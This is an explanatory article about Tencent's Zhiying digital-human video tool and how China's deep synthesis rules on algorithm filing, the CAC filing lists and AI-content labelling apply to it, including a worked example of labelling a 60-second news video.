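# Tencent Zhiying: AI presenter videos under China's deep synthesis rules

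## What Tencent Zhiying does and who uses it

Tencent Zhiying (腾讯智影), also known as ZenVideo, is a browser-based video tool from the Chinese internet company Tencent. A user types a script or uploads a recording, and the software produces a video of a digital human, a computer-generated figure that moves and speaks the words. Some digital humans are stock characters that any customer can pick from a menu. Others, called cloned presenters, copy the face or voice of a particular real person.

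Chinese law treats such videos as deep synthesis, its term for using generative algorithms to make or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The term is broader than the English "deepfake" because it covers an obviously artificial newsreader as well as a forged likeness of a politician. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions with two ministries. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023, eleven weeks before Tencent presented Zhiying.

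The Provisions distinguish three roles. A service provider offers deep synthesis services to users, a technical supporter supplies the technology behind the service, and a user makes or spreads content with the service. When a shop owner makes an advertisement with Zhiying, the shop owner is the user and Tencent is the service provider. If Tencent licensed Zhiying's speech software to another company's app, Tencent would be that app's technical supporter.

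### The launch in March 2023

Yao Tianheng, a vice-president of Tencent's Content Platform Department, presented Zhiying on 30 March 2023. Pandaily's *Tencent Releases An Intelligent Creation Assistant* describes the event as the debut of a new product, but *Tencent Launches Smart Creation AI Assistant, Is Developing ChatGPT-Like Bot* (Zhang, 2023) describes Zhiying as an updated version of Tencent's assistant. Some form of the tool was therefore probably available earlier, although neither article gives a first release date. If it was already running when the Provisions took effect in January, they applied to it from that day.

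Both accounts connect the product with Yao's department. Marcus Endicott's profile of Tencent on his personal website also lists ZenVideo as the company's consumer-facing creation tool, separate from the digital humans that Tencent sells to enterprises through its cloud business. The department's name doesn't identify which Tencent subsidiary is legally the service provider. The subsidiary's name is useful for searching the CAC's June 2023 list of filed algorithms.

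Yao argued that creators struggle to produce large amounts of professional material and to rework what ordinary users upload, and that AI could share the work at every stage, from the first idea to the final polish. Zhang listed functions that go well beyond presenters: copying a person's image and voice, dubbing text, converting text to video, making templates, editing online and removing watermarks. Removing watermarks could conflict with China's later requirements to label AI-made video, though Zhang did not specify which watermarks the function was meant for.

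### From script to finished video

Before Zhiying's launch, Tencent Research Institute (2022), the company's think tank, published an industry report with Tencent Cloud and a start-up incubator. The report classifies digital humans in several ways, including whether they are 2D or 3D and whether software controls them or a human performer does, often through motion capture. Zhiying's presenters are software-driven, which accounts for much of the saving because nobody has to stand in front of a camera or wear sensors each time the script changes.

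To make a video, the user pastes in a script or uploads recorded audio, which skips speech generation. The user then chooses a digital human. According to Pandaily, Zhiying offered dozens of styles of digital human at launch, and users could choose the figure's looks and clothing and add actions and a background.

If the input is text, the software must first convert it to speech. A text-to-speech system generally works out how to pronounce each word, predicts the length and pitch of each sound, and generates audio from those predictions. Pronunciation is harder to work out in Chinese because many characters have more than one reading. The character 行, for example, is *xíng* when it means "to go" and *háng* in the word for "bank", and a wrong guess is obvious to any listener. Zhiying lets users correct these errors by hand and adjust the speed and pauses. (Pandaily's English text calls these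 characters "homophones", which is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese term for characters with several readings.) The voices suit different kinds of work, including news, short videos and audio novels. An entry in the software directory Moge, *腾讯智影*, gives their number as nearly 100.

The figure's mouth must now match the sound. Tencent has not explained Zhiying's method in detail, but the general approach is well known. Tencent Research Institute set out a common framework with separate modules for the figure's appearance, speech and animation, for combining sound and picture, and for interacting with an audience. A presenter video doesn't need the interaction module because viewers don't talk to the figure. For a 2D figure, a deep learning model trained on video of a real person generates new images of that person. For a 3D figure, software moves the parts of a 3D model and renders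 the result as images. In both cases, the system has to predict a mouth shape for each moment of the audio, and small timing errors are noticeable.

The remaining work is ordinary editing, such as dividing the material into scenes and adding filters or special effects. The Moge entry also lists automatic subtitles, shared editing and review for teams, and a converter that turns horizontal video into vertical while keeping the main subject in the frame. The user then exports the file or publishes it from within the platform. Mergeek's *腾讯智影*, an entry in another product directory, describes the same process from collecting material to publication. Both entries are catalogue descriptions of advertised features, not evidence of how well those features work.

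According to Pandaily, Yao said in the presentation that a user could dub and publish a 1,000-word script in two minutes. "Word" here almost certainly means a Chinese character. A Mandarin newsreader gets through roughly 250 to 300 characters a minute, so the recording would last between three and four minutes, and the software would have to produce speech faster than a person could read it aloud. That is plausible for speech synthesis, but the figure covers only the audio. For a complete video with a digital human, Tencent promised only "a few minutes" and didn't say how long the video was. Both figures are Tencent's own.

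Zhiying can also turn text into video without a presenter. According to Pandaily, creators supply the text and no longer have to collect and process the material themselves. The software presents the material in segments that they can rearrange and edit. This suggests that the software matches existing pictures and clips to passages of the script, unlike newer models that generate every frame from a description. A video made entirely from real footage still contains deep synthesis if a synthetic voice reads the script.

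### Copied and converted voices

Zhiying offers both voice cloning and voice conversion. In voice cloning, the system learns how a person sounds from recordings and can then read any text in that voice, with the software setting the rhythm and emphasis. In voice conversion, someone speaks first, and the system makes the speech sound like another person while keeping the original rhythm. Conversion suits dramatic work better because it preserves an actor's timing and hesitations.

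Yao demonstrated conversion on stage with Ye Wenjie, a character in the science fiction story *The Three-Body Problem*. Pandaily reported that Tencent had copied the character's voice beforehand and that the software could turn any recorded speech into it. Yao used it to provide narration for the character. The copied voice presumably came from a performer, but Pandaily does not name her or mention whether she had given permission, which Chinese consent rules address. The demonstration also has limited value as a test of quality, because Tencent chose both the voice and the lines and reported no comparison with other systems or with listeners' judgements.

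A third use of the same technology, editing existing recordings, may matter more in daily work. Zhiying's speech recognition finds redundant words in a recording and cuts them. Voice cloning can then replace whole sentences, so an editor can fix a wrong date or price without calling the speaker back to the studio. But it also puts sentences the speaker never said into a genuine recording, and viewers have little chance of noticing where the real speech stops.

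### Cloned presenters and livestream hosts

To make a cloned presenter, the customer uploads pictures, video and audio of a person, and Zhiying builds a digital human from them. The customer then makes the video in the same way as with any other presenter. Neither Pandaily nor Zhang reports how much footage Tencent required, how long training took or what the service cost. Neither describes Tencent checking whether the person in the footage is the person uploading it.

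It is unsafe to guess Zhiying's requirements from those of its competitors, because they vary so much across the industry. In 2022 Tencent Research Institute estimated that a 2D figure took hours to days to build, and a 3D figure modelled by hand took about a month. It also described AI systems that made a 3D figure from an uploaded photo or video in a minute, though it considered this method still immature. Xinhua's *Empresa china de IA, iFlytek, presenta su generador de humanos digitales* (2026) reported that a realistic digital human had usually required about two hours of footage and a long period of training, but that iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company, now needed a single photograph.

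Cloned presenters can also host livestreams. According to Pandaily, they can broadcast, give interviews and interact with viewers at any hour, "without any limitations of time or space". Continuous broadcasting is plausible because a digital human can repeat a product script all night. Interviews are harder because someone or something has to work out the answers. Tencent was still developing its own ChatGPT-like system when Zhiying launched, as Zhang reported in the same article, and one of its executives warned that the first product would take many attempts. Early hosts may therefore have relied on prepared replies or a person typing behind the scenes, though this is an inference from the timing, since neither report explains how the interaction worked.

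### Tencent Cloud AI Digital Human

Many of the details circulating about Tencent's cloned presenters belong to another product, Tencent Cloud AI Digital Human, which the company's cloud business sells to organisations such as banks, insurers and government bodies. Tencent Cloud offers figures that read out a script and figures that hold a conversation in real time, and refers buyers to its staff for a price. It needs a three-minute video to make its simpler 2D copies, or studio recordings and about two weeks of training to make its better ones. Tencent Cloud's *Pricing Guide* (2025) divides the offer into a figure, a broadcasting service and an interactive service, and customers must buy the figure with at least one of the services. Developers can also build the figures into their own software through programming interfaces. The timing of the announcements has made the two products easy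 to confuse. ForkLog's *Tencent unveils platform for creating digital humans* (2023) reported the cloud business's tool for making digital doubles on 28 April 2023, four weeks after Yao's presentation. Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Releases Low-cost Digital Human Production Platform* describes a similar-sounding service, also from the cloud business, in which customers would import video and voice recordings to train their own figure. The three-minute requirement, the two weeks of training, the sales terms and the banking customers are therefore not evidence about Zhiying.

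### Customers, prices and present status

The uses Zhiying's promoters have in mind were familiar before 2023. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, discussed online shopping, film and television, and news broadcasting in its *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*, written before ChatGPT appeared. Tencent Research Institute reports that digital humans also presented weather reports and sign-language commentary around the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, but it does not connect them with Zhiying.

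For Zhiying itself, the *腾讯智影* entry at Moge suggests much the same range:

- product demonstrations and sales streams that run around the clock
- teaching videos with digital instructors
- news items with digital anchors
- written articles turned into social media videos
- staff training and internal company messages

These are suggested uses, and the entry names no customer for any of them. There are no reliable figures for how many news organisations, schools or shops have used Zhiying, or how many people subscribe. The same entry includes an estimate that about 92% of visits to the website come from mainland China, 3% from Taiwan and 2% from Hong Kong. The method behind the estimate is unknown, but one would expect a large Chinese majority for a tool that Tencent launched for Chinese creators.

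Two estimates of China's digital human market differ widely, and neither shows Zhiying's share. Xinhua reported that the research firm iiMedia valued the core market at 48.06 billion yuan (about 7.1 billion dollars) in 2025 and expected it to reach 93.56 billion by 2030. Tencent Research Institute had earlier quoted a forecast by another firm, IDC, of only 10.24 billion yuan by 2026 for digital humans that run on AI. The two firms are evidently counting different things. Xinhua added that industry observers still saw deployment lagging behind the market's growth.

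The best evidence on price is a check by Yicai Global, the news service Zhang writes for, which found at launch that only a small part of Zhiying's AI functions was free. Mergeek calls Zhiying a free online platform, which may mean only that opening an account and doing basic editing cost nothing. There is no reliable figure for the price of a subscription, at launch or now, or of a cloned presenter.

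Whether the service still runs in late 2026 is also unconfirmed. Moge lists it as both 腾讯智影 and Zenvideo, but the page is undated, and directories often keep entries for closed products. Tencent has meanwhile released other AI video tools. On 24 June 2026 its streaming service, Tencent Video, presented WorkRally, a system for professional studios with separate editions for film and television, animation and AI-made comic dramas. Its stated uses include concept design, computer-generated creatures and scene compositing, which are very different from making a video of a presenter reading a script. Caijing's report on the presentation, *行业进入转身关键期 腾讯视频以精品+AI双驱重构长视频生态* (2026), does not mention Zhiying, so it gives no evidence that WorkRally has replaced Zhiying or is a new name for it.

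## Algorithm filing and the June 2023 list

Algorithm filing (算法备案) is the duty to register certain algorithms with the CAC, which publishes lists of them. For deep synthesis, the duty comes from Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which uses the filing procedure in the older Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, in force since March 2022. A service provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Technical supporters must follow the same procedure. Users, such as a shop owner who makes an advertisement with Zhiying, do not have to file.

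### Who must file

The Deep Synthesis Provisions don't define "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", so lawyers take the meaning from rules on security assessments that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short videos, livestreaming, mini-programs and similar services, and any service that includes such a function. They also cover any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

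The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the phrase broadly in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. It says a service may qualify if its direct or indirect audience is open and unspecified, or if users can comment, leave messages or publish. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, writing for the law firm Guantao, go slightly further in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* and suggest that any information service offered to the public may be covered. Law firms have reason to advise caution, and Han Kun relies on its experience rather than on a ruling. Still, Zhiying is not a borderline case, because its users make short videos and AI livestream hosts and can publish from within the platform.

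A company that is both provider and technical supporter for the same algorithm must file once in each role, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide from a third law firm, Zhong Lun. A company that buys the technology from a supplier and offers it to end users must file as a provider, whatever the supplier has filed. If subsidiaries in a corporate group share an algorithm, the group can choose the subsidiary that controls it as the filing entity. A filing for Zhiying could therefore be under the name of a Tencent company with no obvious connection to the product.

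### What a company submits, and when

Companies file through an online system run by the CAC, where deep synthesis and "generative synthesis" algorithms share a single category. Zhong Lun divides the process into three steps:

1. The company gives its own details and uploads a document on its algorithm security department and internal policies, including those for emergencies and ethical review. CAC staff must accept this before the company can continue.
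2. The company describes the algorithm and uploads a self-assessment report and a text for publication.
3. A service provider describes the products that use the algorithm and what they do. A technical supporter describes the technical support it supplies.

The self-assessment report is the most demanding of these documents. It covers the algorithm's workflow, data and model, its use in the service, its risks, the measures against them and the company's conclusions about security. Service providers must also explain how they moderate content, mark generated material, correct rumours and protect users' rights. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, also lists a signed commitment.

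A provider must file within ten working days of starting its service, so the law allows it to launch before filing. The CAC then has thirty working days to complete the filing, but Han Kun wrote in August 2023 that the process usually took two to three months because companies often had to correct their documents.

If Zhiying's service began with Yao's presentation on 30 March 2023, Tencent's ten working days to file ended in mid-April. A filing made then would normally have been completed between mid-June and mid-July, so Tencent could have filed on time and still missed the June list. If an earlier version was already online, the deadline would probably have fallen sooner.

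### Filing compared with a licence

A licence permits a company to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, while a filing puts information on record with an authority. Article 19 uses only the Chinese word for filing, 备案, but Liu Tianlong (2025) reports that the procedure's legal character is disputed. Liu's article, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, appeared in a university's social science journal and covers the parallel duty for recommendation algorithms. Liu argues that the law should treat filing as an "administrative fact", meaning roughly that the authority records something without granting a right.

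In practice, a missing filing can have much the same consequences as a missing licence. Article 13 requires app stores to check whether deep synthesis apps have completed their filings and security assessments, and to refuse, suspend or remove those that break the rules. Han Kun reports that one leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. The store told developers that they lacked the necessary licences and referred them to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Its notice mentioned a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is separate from a CAC filing, so even a large platform conflated the two. Zhiying works in a browser and doesn't depend on an app store in the same way, but regulators can order any deep synthesis service to suspend new registrations or other functions if they find a serious security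 risk.

News reports often described the June 2023 list as a form of permission. Cai, in *China publishes white list of deep fake providers to preserve national security*, called it a "white list" of "approved suppliers", though the article also said companies had filed the algorithms to comply with the Provisions. The CAC's own title, as recorded in Han Kun's catalogue of new regulations for June 2023, described it only as an announcement on the release of filing information for deep synthesis service algorithms. "Approved" has some basis, since CAC staff can send documents back for correction, but it wrongly suggests that the CAC tested each product and found it safe.

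### Security assessments and generative AI registration

Article 20 separately requires a provider to carry out a security assessment when it launches a new product or function with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities. Article 15 requires both providers and technical supporters to assess any tool that generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information, regardless of its effect on public opinion. They can do this assessment themselves or hire a specialist. Zhiying's copied faces and voices fall within the wording of Article 15.

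The self-assessment report in an algorithm filing covers some of what these other duties require, but it doesn't necessarily meet them. Han Kun found that the CAC, the police and the industry ministry each had its own assessment system in 2023, and that it was unclear whether the government would merge them.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, added obligations for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Guangzhou's guide describes two procedures under these rules, both separate from algorithm filing. In large-model filing, a company applies through its provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the CAC. Registration is for services that connect to a model another company has already filed, for instance through a programming interface. Both procedures began after the June 2023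 list, so that list can't show whether a company completed either.

Law firms differ on whether these rules changed the timing of algorithm filing. Zhong Lun wrote that generative AI services must complete the filing before entering the market. According to Han Kun, Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers companies back to the older procedure, which gives them ten working days after launch to file. Companies that need an app store would be wise to file early in either case.

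### The list of 20 June 2023

The CAC published its first list of filed deep synthesis algorithms, with 41 entries, on 20 June 2023. *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms* (Zhang, 2023) reported that the entries were divided between service providers and technical supporters. The providers' algorithms were mostly for consumer apps, such as Baidu's text-to-image system, while the supporters' were mostly for business customers.

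Some reports confused algorithms with companies. TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023) described a list of 41 companies, and Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023) referred to 41 providers. Jin Rong (金荣, 2023), in *首批算法备案清单发布*, a research note for the brokerage Huaan Securities, counted 41 algorithms belonging to 26 companies. Several companies had more than one entry, and Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk had four. Han Kun noted that most of the algorithms produced text, speech or images. Video was less common, although the list included an algorithm for short videos from Kuaishou, a video platform.

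### Tencent's entries and the claim about Zhiying

Jin names three Tencent algorithms on the list:

- Tencent Cloud face fusion (腾讯云人脸融合算法)
- Tencent Cloud speech synthesis (腾讯云语音合成算法)
- Tencent Meeting virtual backgrounds (腾讯会议虚拟背景算法)

Zhang places Tencent Cloud's face algorithm among the technical supporters, which fits a cloud business that sells technology to other companies. Neither author gives the roles of the other two algorithms. Tencent Meeting is Tencent's own video-conferencing service, so its entry may well be a provider's filing, but that is a guess from the name. The filing entities and stated purposes of all three are also unconfirmed, as are the exact products that used the two cloud algorithms.

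The claim that Zhiying was on the June 2023 list is unconfirmed. Neither Jin nor Zhang names it, but neither gives the complete list. Jin names 22 of the 41 algorithms and mentions two companies, Damai and Zhipu, without naming their entries. At least two of the remaining 19 algorithms must belong to those companies, so at most 17 could include an entry for Zhiying.

Zhiying's absence from Jin's selection is weak evidence against the claim. Jin was writing for investors and might have been expected to pick out a new Tencent video tool, but an algorithm's name doesn't always reveal the product that uses it. One entry from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, names its video editor, Jianying, but Tencent Cloud's speech entry gives only the supplier and the function. An entry for Zhiying could have had an equally general name, with the product mentioned only in the details.

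Tencent Cloud's filing for a text-to-speech algorithm does not settle the question. Zhiying also turns text into speech, but there is no evidence that it used Tencent Cloud's system. Even if it did, a filing by Tencent Cloud as technical supporter would not replace the separate filing that Zhong Lun says a service provider must make. The face fusion entry is even weaker evidence, because "face fusion" usually means blending one person's face into another image, and a presenter video needs a face that moves in time with speech.

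Searching the full entries on the CAC's list by product and company, as well as by algorithm name, would settle the matter. A search of the June list alone could miss an earlier filing. Han Kun counted four general lists of algorithms between August 2022 and April 2023, and these also had a category for generative synthesis. Zhiying's website is another place to look, because Article 19 requires companies that have filed to display their filing number prominently and link to the published information. A number there would show that Tencent had filed, but would not by itself show that the filing was on the June list.

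### What the public can learn from a filing

A filing shows the public which company is responsible for an algorithm and whether that company acts as provider or supporter. The published text should also explain the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, what it is for and where the company uses it. For a tool like Zhiying, the filing could help a viewer find out which Tencent subsidiary is legally responsible for a synthetic presenter.

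The published text is separate from the self-assessment report, where the company sets out its data, risks and safeguards in detail. Zhong Lun found no detailed CAC requirements for the published text and advised companies to follow industry practice without revealing trade secrets. Liu criticises the unclear limits on what companies must file and the lack of a proper system for publishing it. A published entry is therefore poor evidence of how often a system makes mistakes or whether its safeguards work. It also does not prove that anyone agreed to the use of their face or voice in a particular video.

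### Later lists and the position in 2026

The lists soon became much longer. The CAC published the second on 1 September 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. Feng (2024), in *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, gives the size of five of the first seven lists:

| List | Algorithms |
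|---|---:|
| June 2023 | 41 |
| February 2024 | 266 |
| April 2024 | 394 |
| June 2024 | 492 |
| August 2024 | 487 |

These five lists contain 1,680 algorithms. Feng also reports that each list was longer than the last until August 2024, so the two missing lists must each have had between 42 and 265 entries. That puts the total after seven lists between about 1,760 and 2,210. Cai Peng, a partner at Zhong Lun, told Feng that the growth reflected a clearer working process between the CAC and applicants. The rapid spread of generative AI products presumably contributed too.

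Feng mentions one Tencent entry from August 2024, a search algorithm in WeChat, the company's messaging app. There is no confirmed entry for Zhiying on any of the later lists either, but the lists have so many entries that a few examples in a news report can't rule one out.

Algorithm filing was still required in 2026. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an April 2026 survey of Chinese AI rules, lists it as a requirement for both service providers and technical supporters, and lists generative AI filing or registration separately. The survey applies the condition about public opinion and social mobilization to both roles, although Article 19 states it expressly only for providers.

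The AI ethics rules that took effect in March 2026 require outside experts to re-examine certain high-risk projects, including algorithms capable of guiding public thinking. According to Han Kun, a company can skip this re-examination if it has already completed a deep synthesis or similar filing that included an ethics review.

Draft rules specifically for digital humans followed in April 2026. They would cover virtual presenters offered to the public in mainland China, such as Zhiying's. Han Kun's summary of the main requirements includes no new filing procedure, so Article 19 would probably still govern how the presenters' algorithms are registered.

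## Labels on AI-made video and limits on AI news

Chinese rules require two kinds of label on AI-made video. The visible label is a mark that viewers or listeners can notice. The hidden label, stored in the file's data, identifies the video as AI-made and names its source. The service that makes the video must always add the hidden label, and must add the visible one if the video could mislead the public. The platform that hosts the video must check for labels and add its own notice, and the person who posts the video must declare that it is AI-made.

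### Articles 16 to 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions

Both labels originated in the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 16 covers everything that users make with a deep synthesis service. The provider must mark this content without interfering with its use, and must keep logs. The later Labelling Measures treat Article 16 as the basis for the hidden label, although the article doesn't use the word "hidden".

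Article 17 requires a prominent label when a service may confuse or mislead the public. It lists synthetic and imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, manipulated faces and poses, text that imitates a human writer, realistic immersive scenes, and other services that generate or significantly alter content. A cloned presenter with a cloned voice fits several of these categories. For other services, the provider only has to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

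Article 18 bars anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide these marks. The three articles gave companies little practical guidance, since Article 17 requires only that the label be in a "reasonable" position and doesn't specify its wording or size.

### What the 2025 rules added

In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies filled these gaps with the Labelling Measures, also translated as *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, gives the technical details. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes mandatory standards as having almost the same authority as laws and regulations. Standards prefixed "GB/T" are only recommendations.

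The standard sets these requirements for the visible label on a video:

- **Wording:** text that includes "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, together with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both
- **Place:** an edge or corner of the opening picture, with further labels allowed in the middle and at the end
- **Size:** characters at least 5% as high as the shortest side of the picture
- **Duration:** at least two seconds at normal playback speed

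The typeface must be clear as well. Article 4 of the Measures also requires a prominent notice around the area where the video plays. If a service lets users download, copy or export a video, the file must contain a visible label that meets the requirements.

According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), an earlier draft guide called for text at least 20 pixels high, or covering at least 0.3% of the screen, to be displayed continuously. The final standard requires larger text on most videos but allows it to disappear after two seconds.

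Audio files have separate rules, which matter for anyone who uses Zhiying only to make a voice track. The label can be a spoken announcement with the same two elements as the written one, or a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". Either kind can come at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. A spoken label must be at normal speed, which the standard defines as about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute, so an eight-syllable announcement would take three to four seconds.

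### A 60-second news video

Suppose a user makes a news video in Zhiying with a cloned presenter and exports it at 1920 by 1080 pixels. The shortest side is 1,080 pixels, so the characters in the label must be at least 54 pixels high (5% of 1,080). A vertical version at 1080 by 1920 would need the same size. Setting the font size to 54 pixels may not be enough, because the visible characters are usually a little shorter than the font size.

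The label must appear when the video opens and stay for at least two seconds. Under the present rules, the picture needs no label for the remaining 58 seconds. The standard's example places 人工智能生成合成 ("generated and synthesised by artificial intelligence") in the bottom right corner. At the minimum size, those eight characters would be about 432 pixels wide, less than a quarter of the picture's width. The shorter AI生成 ("AI-generated") would also be enough.

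Zhiying must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the video. The field's name must include "AIGC", for AI-generated content, and its value has seven parts:

| Part | On export from Zhiying | After upload to a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1, meaning AI-made | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of Zhiying's provider | Unchanged |
| ProduceID | Provider's unique number for the video | Unchanged |
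| ReservedCode1 | Provider's security data, if any | Unchanged |
| ContentPropagator | Same as ContentProducer | Name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | Same as ProduceID | Platform's unique number for the video |
| ReservedCode2 | Usually empty | Platform's security data, if any |

The standard largely limits these values to single-byte characters, which excludes Chinese writing, so a Chinese company would normally enter a code instead of its name. The label doesn't record whose face or voice the video copies, or whether that person agreed. A separate guide explains how to write the label into video files. China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted it four days before the rules took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content*.

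When the user uploads the file to a video platform, Article 10 of the Measures requires the user to declare that it is AI-made and to use the platform's labelling function. The platform must provide that function and remind users to make the declaration. It must also check the metadata, and Article 6 of the Measures ties the notice it places beside the video to what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What the notice tells viewers | Label value |
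|---|---|---:|
| A hidden label identifying the video as AI-made | It is AI-made | 1 |
| No hidden label, but a declaration by the user | It may be AI-made | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of AI | It is suspected of being AI-made | 3 |

The news video reaches the platform with its hidden label intact, so the platform must tell viewers plainly that the video is AI-made. The platform then adds its own name or code and its own number for the video to the label. The file may contain only one metadata label, so these details should replace Zhiying's in the two fields reserved for the platform.

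### Cartoon presenters

An AI-made video needs a hidden label whether or not it looks real, so a video with a cartoon presenter needs one too. Linklaters, a law firm, calls the hidden label a "fundamental mandatory obligation".

Whether a video needs a visible label depends on the risk of confusion. Few viewers would mistake a cartoon fox for a real newsreader, but they might well think that a human actor had recorded its voice. Synthetic speech is on Article 17's list, so a cartoon with a realistic voice probably needs a visible label. If the voice is obviously robotic, Zhiying could argue that offering a labelling function was enough. Viewers on a video platform should see a notice in either case, because users must declare all AI-made content and platforms must check for it.

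The April 2026 draft rules for digital humans would make the distinction less important. They would require prominent "digital human" labels on all virtual human content, according to GDN Online. The lawyer Huang Chunlin (黄春林) includes cartoon figures among the types of digital human in an analysis of the draft, *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*. According to Han Kun, a label containing the words 数字人 ("digital human") would have to stay in the area showing the figure from start to finish. The 60-second news video would then carry a label for 60 seconds instead of two. The service provider, the user and the hosting platform would all be responsible for the label. The rules were still a draft on 5 August 2026, when the law professor Chen Bing (陈兵) discussed them in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, and there is no sign of a final version since.

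### Synthetic speech over real footage

A video with a synthetic voice over real footage should usually have a visible label too, because viewers may mistake the voice for a real person's. The standard has no special rule for such files, but since they are videos, they presumably need written text in the opening picture, even if they also have an audio label.

The usual label, "AI-generated", could mislead viewers when it appears over genuine footage of a flood, because it suggests that the flood is fake. A more exact label, such as AI合成配音 ("AI-synthesised voiceover"), contains both required elements and identifies which part is artificial.

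The hidden label can't show this distinction because its Label value describes the whole file. If an editor replaced one sentence of a real interview with a cloned voice, neither label would show which sentence had changed.

### Files without a visible label

A user may have a legitimate reason to want a clean file. A film editor, for instance, may plan to use four seconds of a digital human in a longer production and label the finished work. Article 9 of the Measures allows a provider to supply a file without a visible label on these conditions:

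1. The user asks for it.
2. The user agreement makes clear that the user must label the content and is responsible for how it is used.
3. The provider keeps logs, including information about who received the file, for at least six months.

The provider may refuse a user's request to omit the visible label. If Zhiying agreed, it would still have to include the hidden label and would remain responsible for the logs. According to answers the CAC published with the Measures, the user must then declare the content as AI-made and add a visible label before releasing it to the public.

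### How easily labels can be removed

Anyone can remove the labels with ordinary editing software. Cutting the first two seconds of the news video would remove the only visible label that the standard requires inside the picture. Cropping the bottom tenth would remove a 54-pixel label near the lower edge. A screen recording also creates a new file without the original's metadata.

Labels can also disappear by accident. If Zhiying's vertical-video converter crops a 1920 by 1080 picture, only about 608 pixels of the width remain, and a label in the corner is lost. To keep the label, Zhiying would have to add it after the conversion.

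Article 10 of the Measures forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions also prohibits removing labels, but doesn't mention malice. The CAC says the Measures refine the existing rules, so a user who removes a label without malice could still breach Article 18. There is no evidence that Zhiying's watermark remover erases AI labels.

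The system also avoids relying on a single label. An expert commentary in Huanqiu, *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, describes a chain that runs from labelling at the source through app-store review and platform checks to the user's declaration. If someone strips both labels from the news video and doesn't declare it, the platform may still detect signs of AI and mark it as suspected AI content. The standard also reserves space in the metadata for security data, such as a digital signature that can reveal changes to the label, but this doesn't help if the metadata has been removed.

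A digital watermark embedded in the picture or sound could survive some of this editing. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, because the CAC considered them technically difficult or potentially expensive. That is a reasonable concession to small providers, but it leaves the system weakest against deliberate deception. Stopping that depends mainly on the platforms' detection software, for which the rules set no minimum accuracy.

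### Limits on AI news

Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions bars providers and users from using deep synthesis to make, copy, publish or spread false news. If the 60-second video reported a factory fire that never happened, it would be unlawful even with a correct 54-pixel label. The Provisions don't define "false news" or mention an exception for satire.

The same article requires anyone who republishes news made with deep synthesis to take it from an "internet news information source organisation". The CAC keeps an official list of these organisations. Reposting a synthetic newsreader's report from an unlisted account can therefore breach the rule even if the report is accurate. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a user who pastes a blogger's report into Zhiying to make a new video, but a cautious user would take the script from a listed source. Original reporting falls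 under separate rules, which require a licence to provide internet news services.

As a deep synthesis provider, Tencent must also review what users put into the service and what comes out, by software or by hand, under Articles 10 and 11. If it finds that someone has used the service to spread false information, it must act to correct the rumour, keep a record and report it to the authorities. For a news video, Tencent should therefore check both the script and the finished file. News organisations that use Zhiying's digital anchors may face further labelling rules, because the CAC has said that special rules for particular activities take precedence over the Measures.

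### Zhiying's practice and official enforcement

There is no reliable record of how Zhiying labels its videos. Article 8 of the Measures requires Zhiying's user agreement to explain the method and style of its labels, but those terms are undocumented. The rule on exported files also applies to Zhiying, but the *腾讯智影* entry at Moge doesn't mention labels. Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2025) require customers to disclose AI output they share publicly, but they cover its international services, so they are not evidence about Zhiying.

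Someone could check much of how Zhiying labels its videos by exporting a short one, measuring the text in its first two seconds and looking for an "AIGC" field in the metadata. The detailed rules don't apply to files exported before September 2025, so the test would need a more recent video.

Evidence on compliance across the industry is also limited. Li Qiangzhi (李强治), an official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, wrote in a commentary published in September 2025 that some leading companies were already developing labelling strategies and tools to detect fakes, but he did not say what share of AI-made content was labelled. He recommended introducing the labelling system in stages because implementing it required far more than adding a technical feature.

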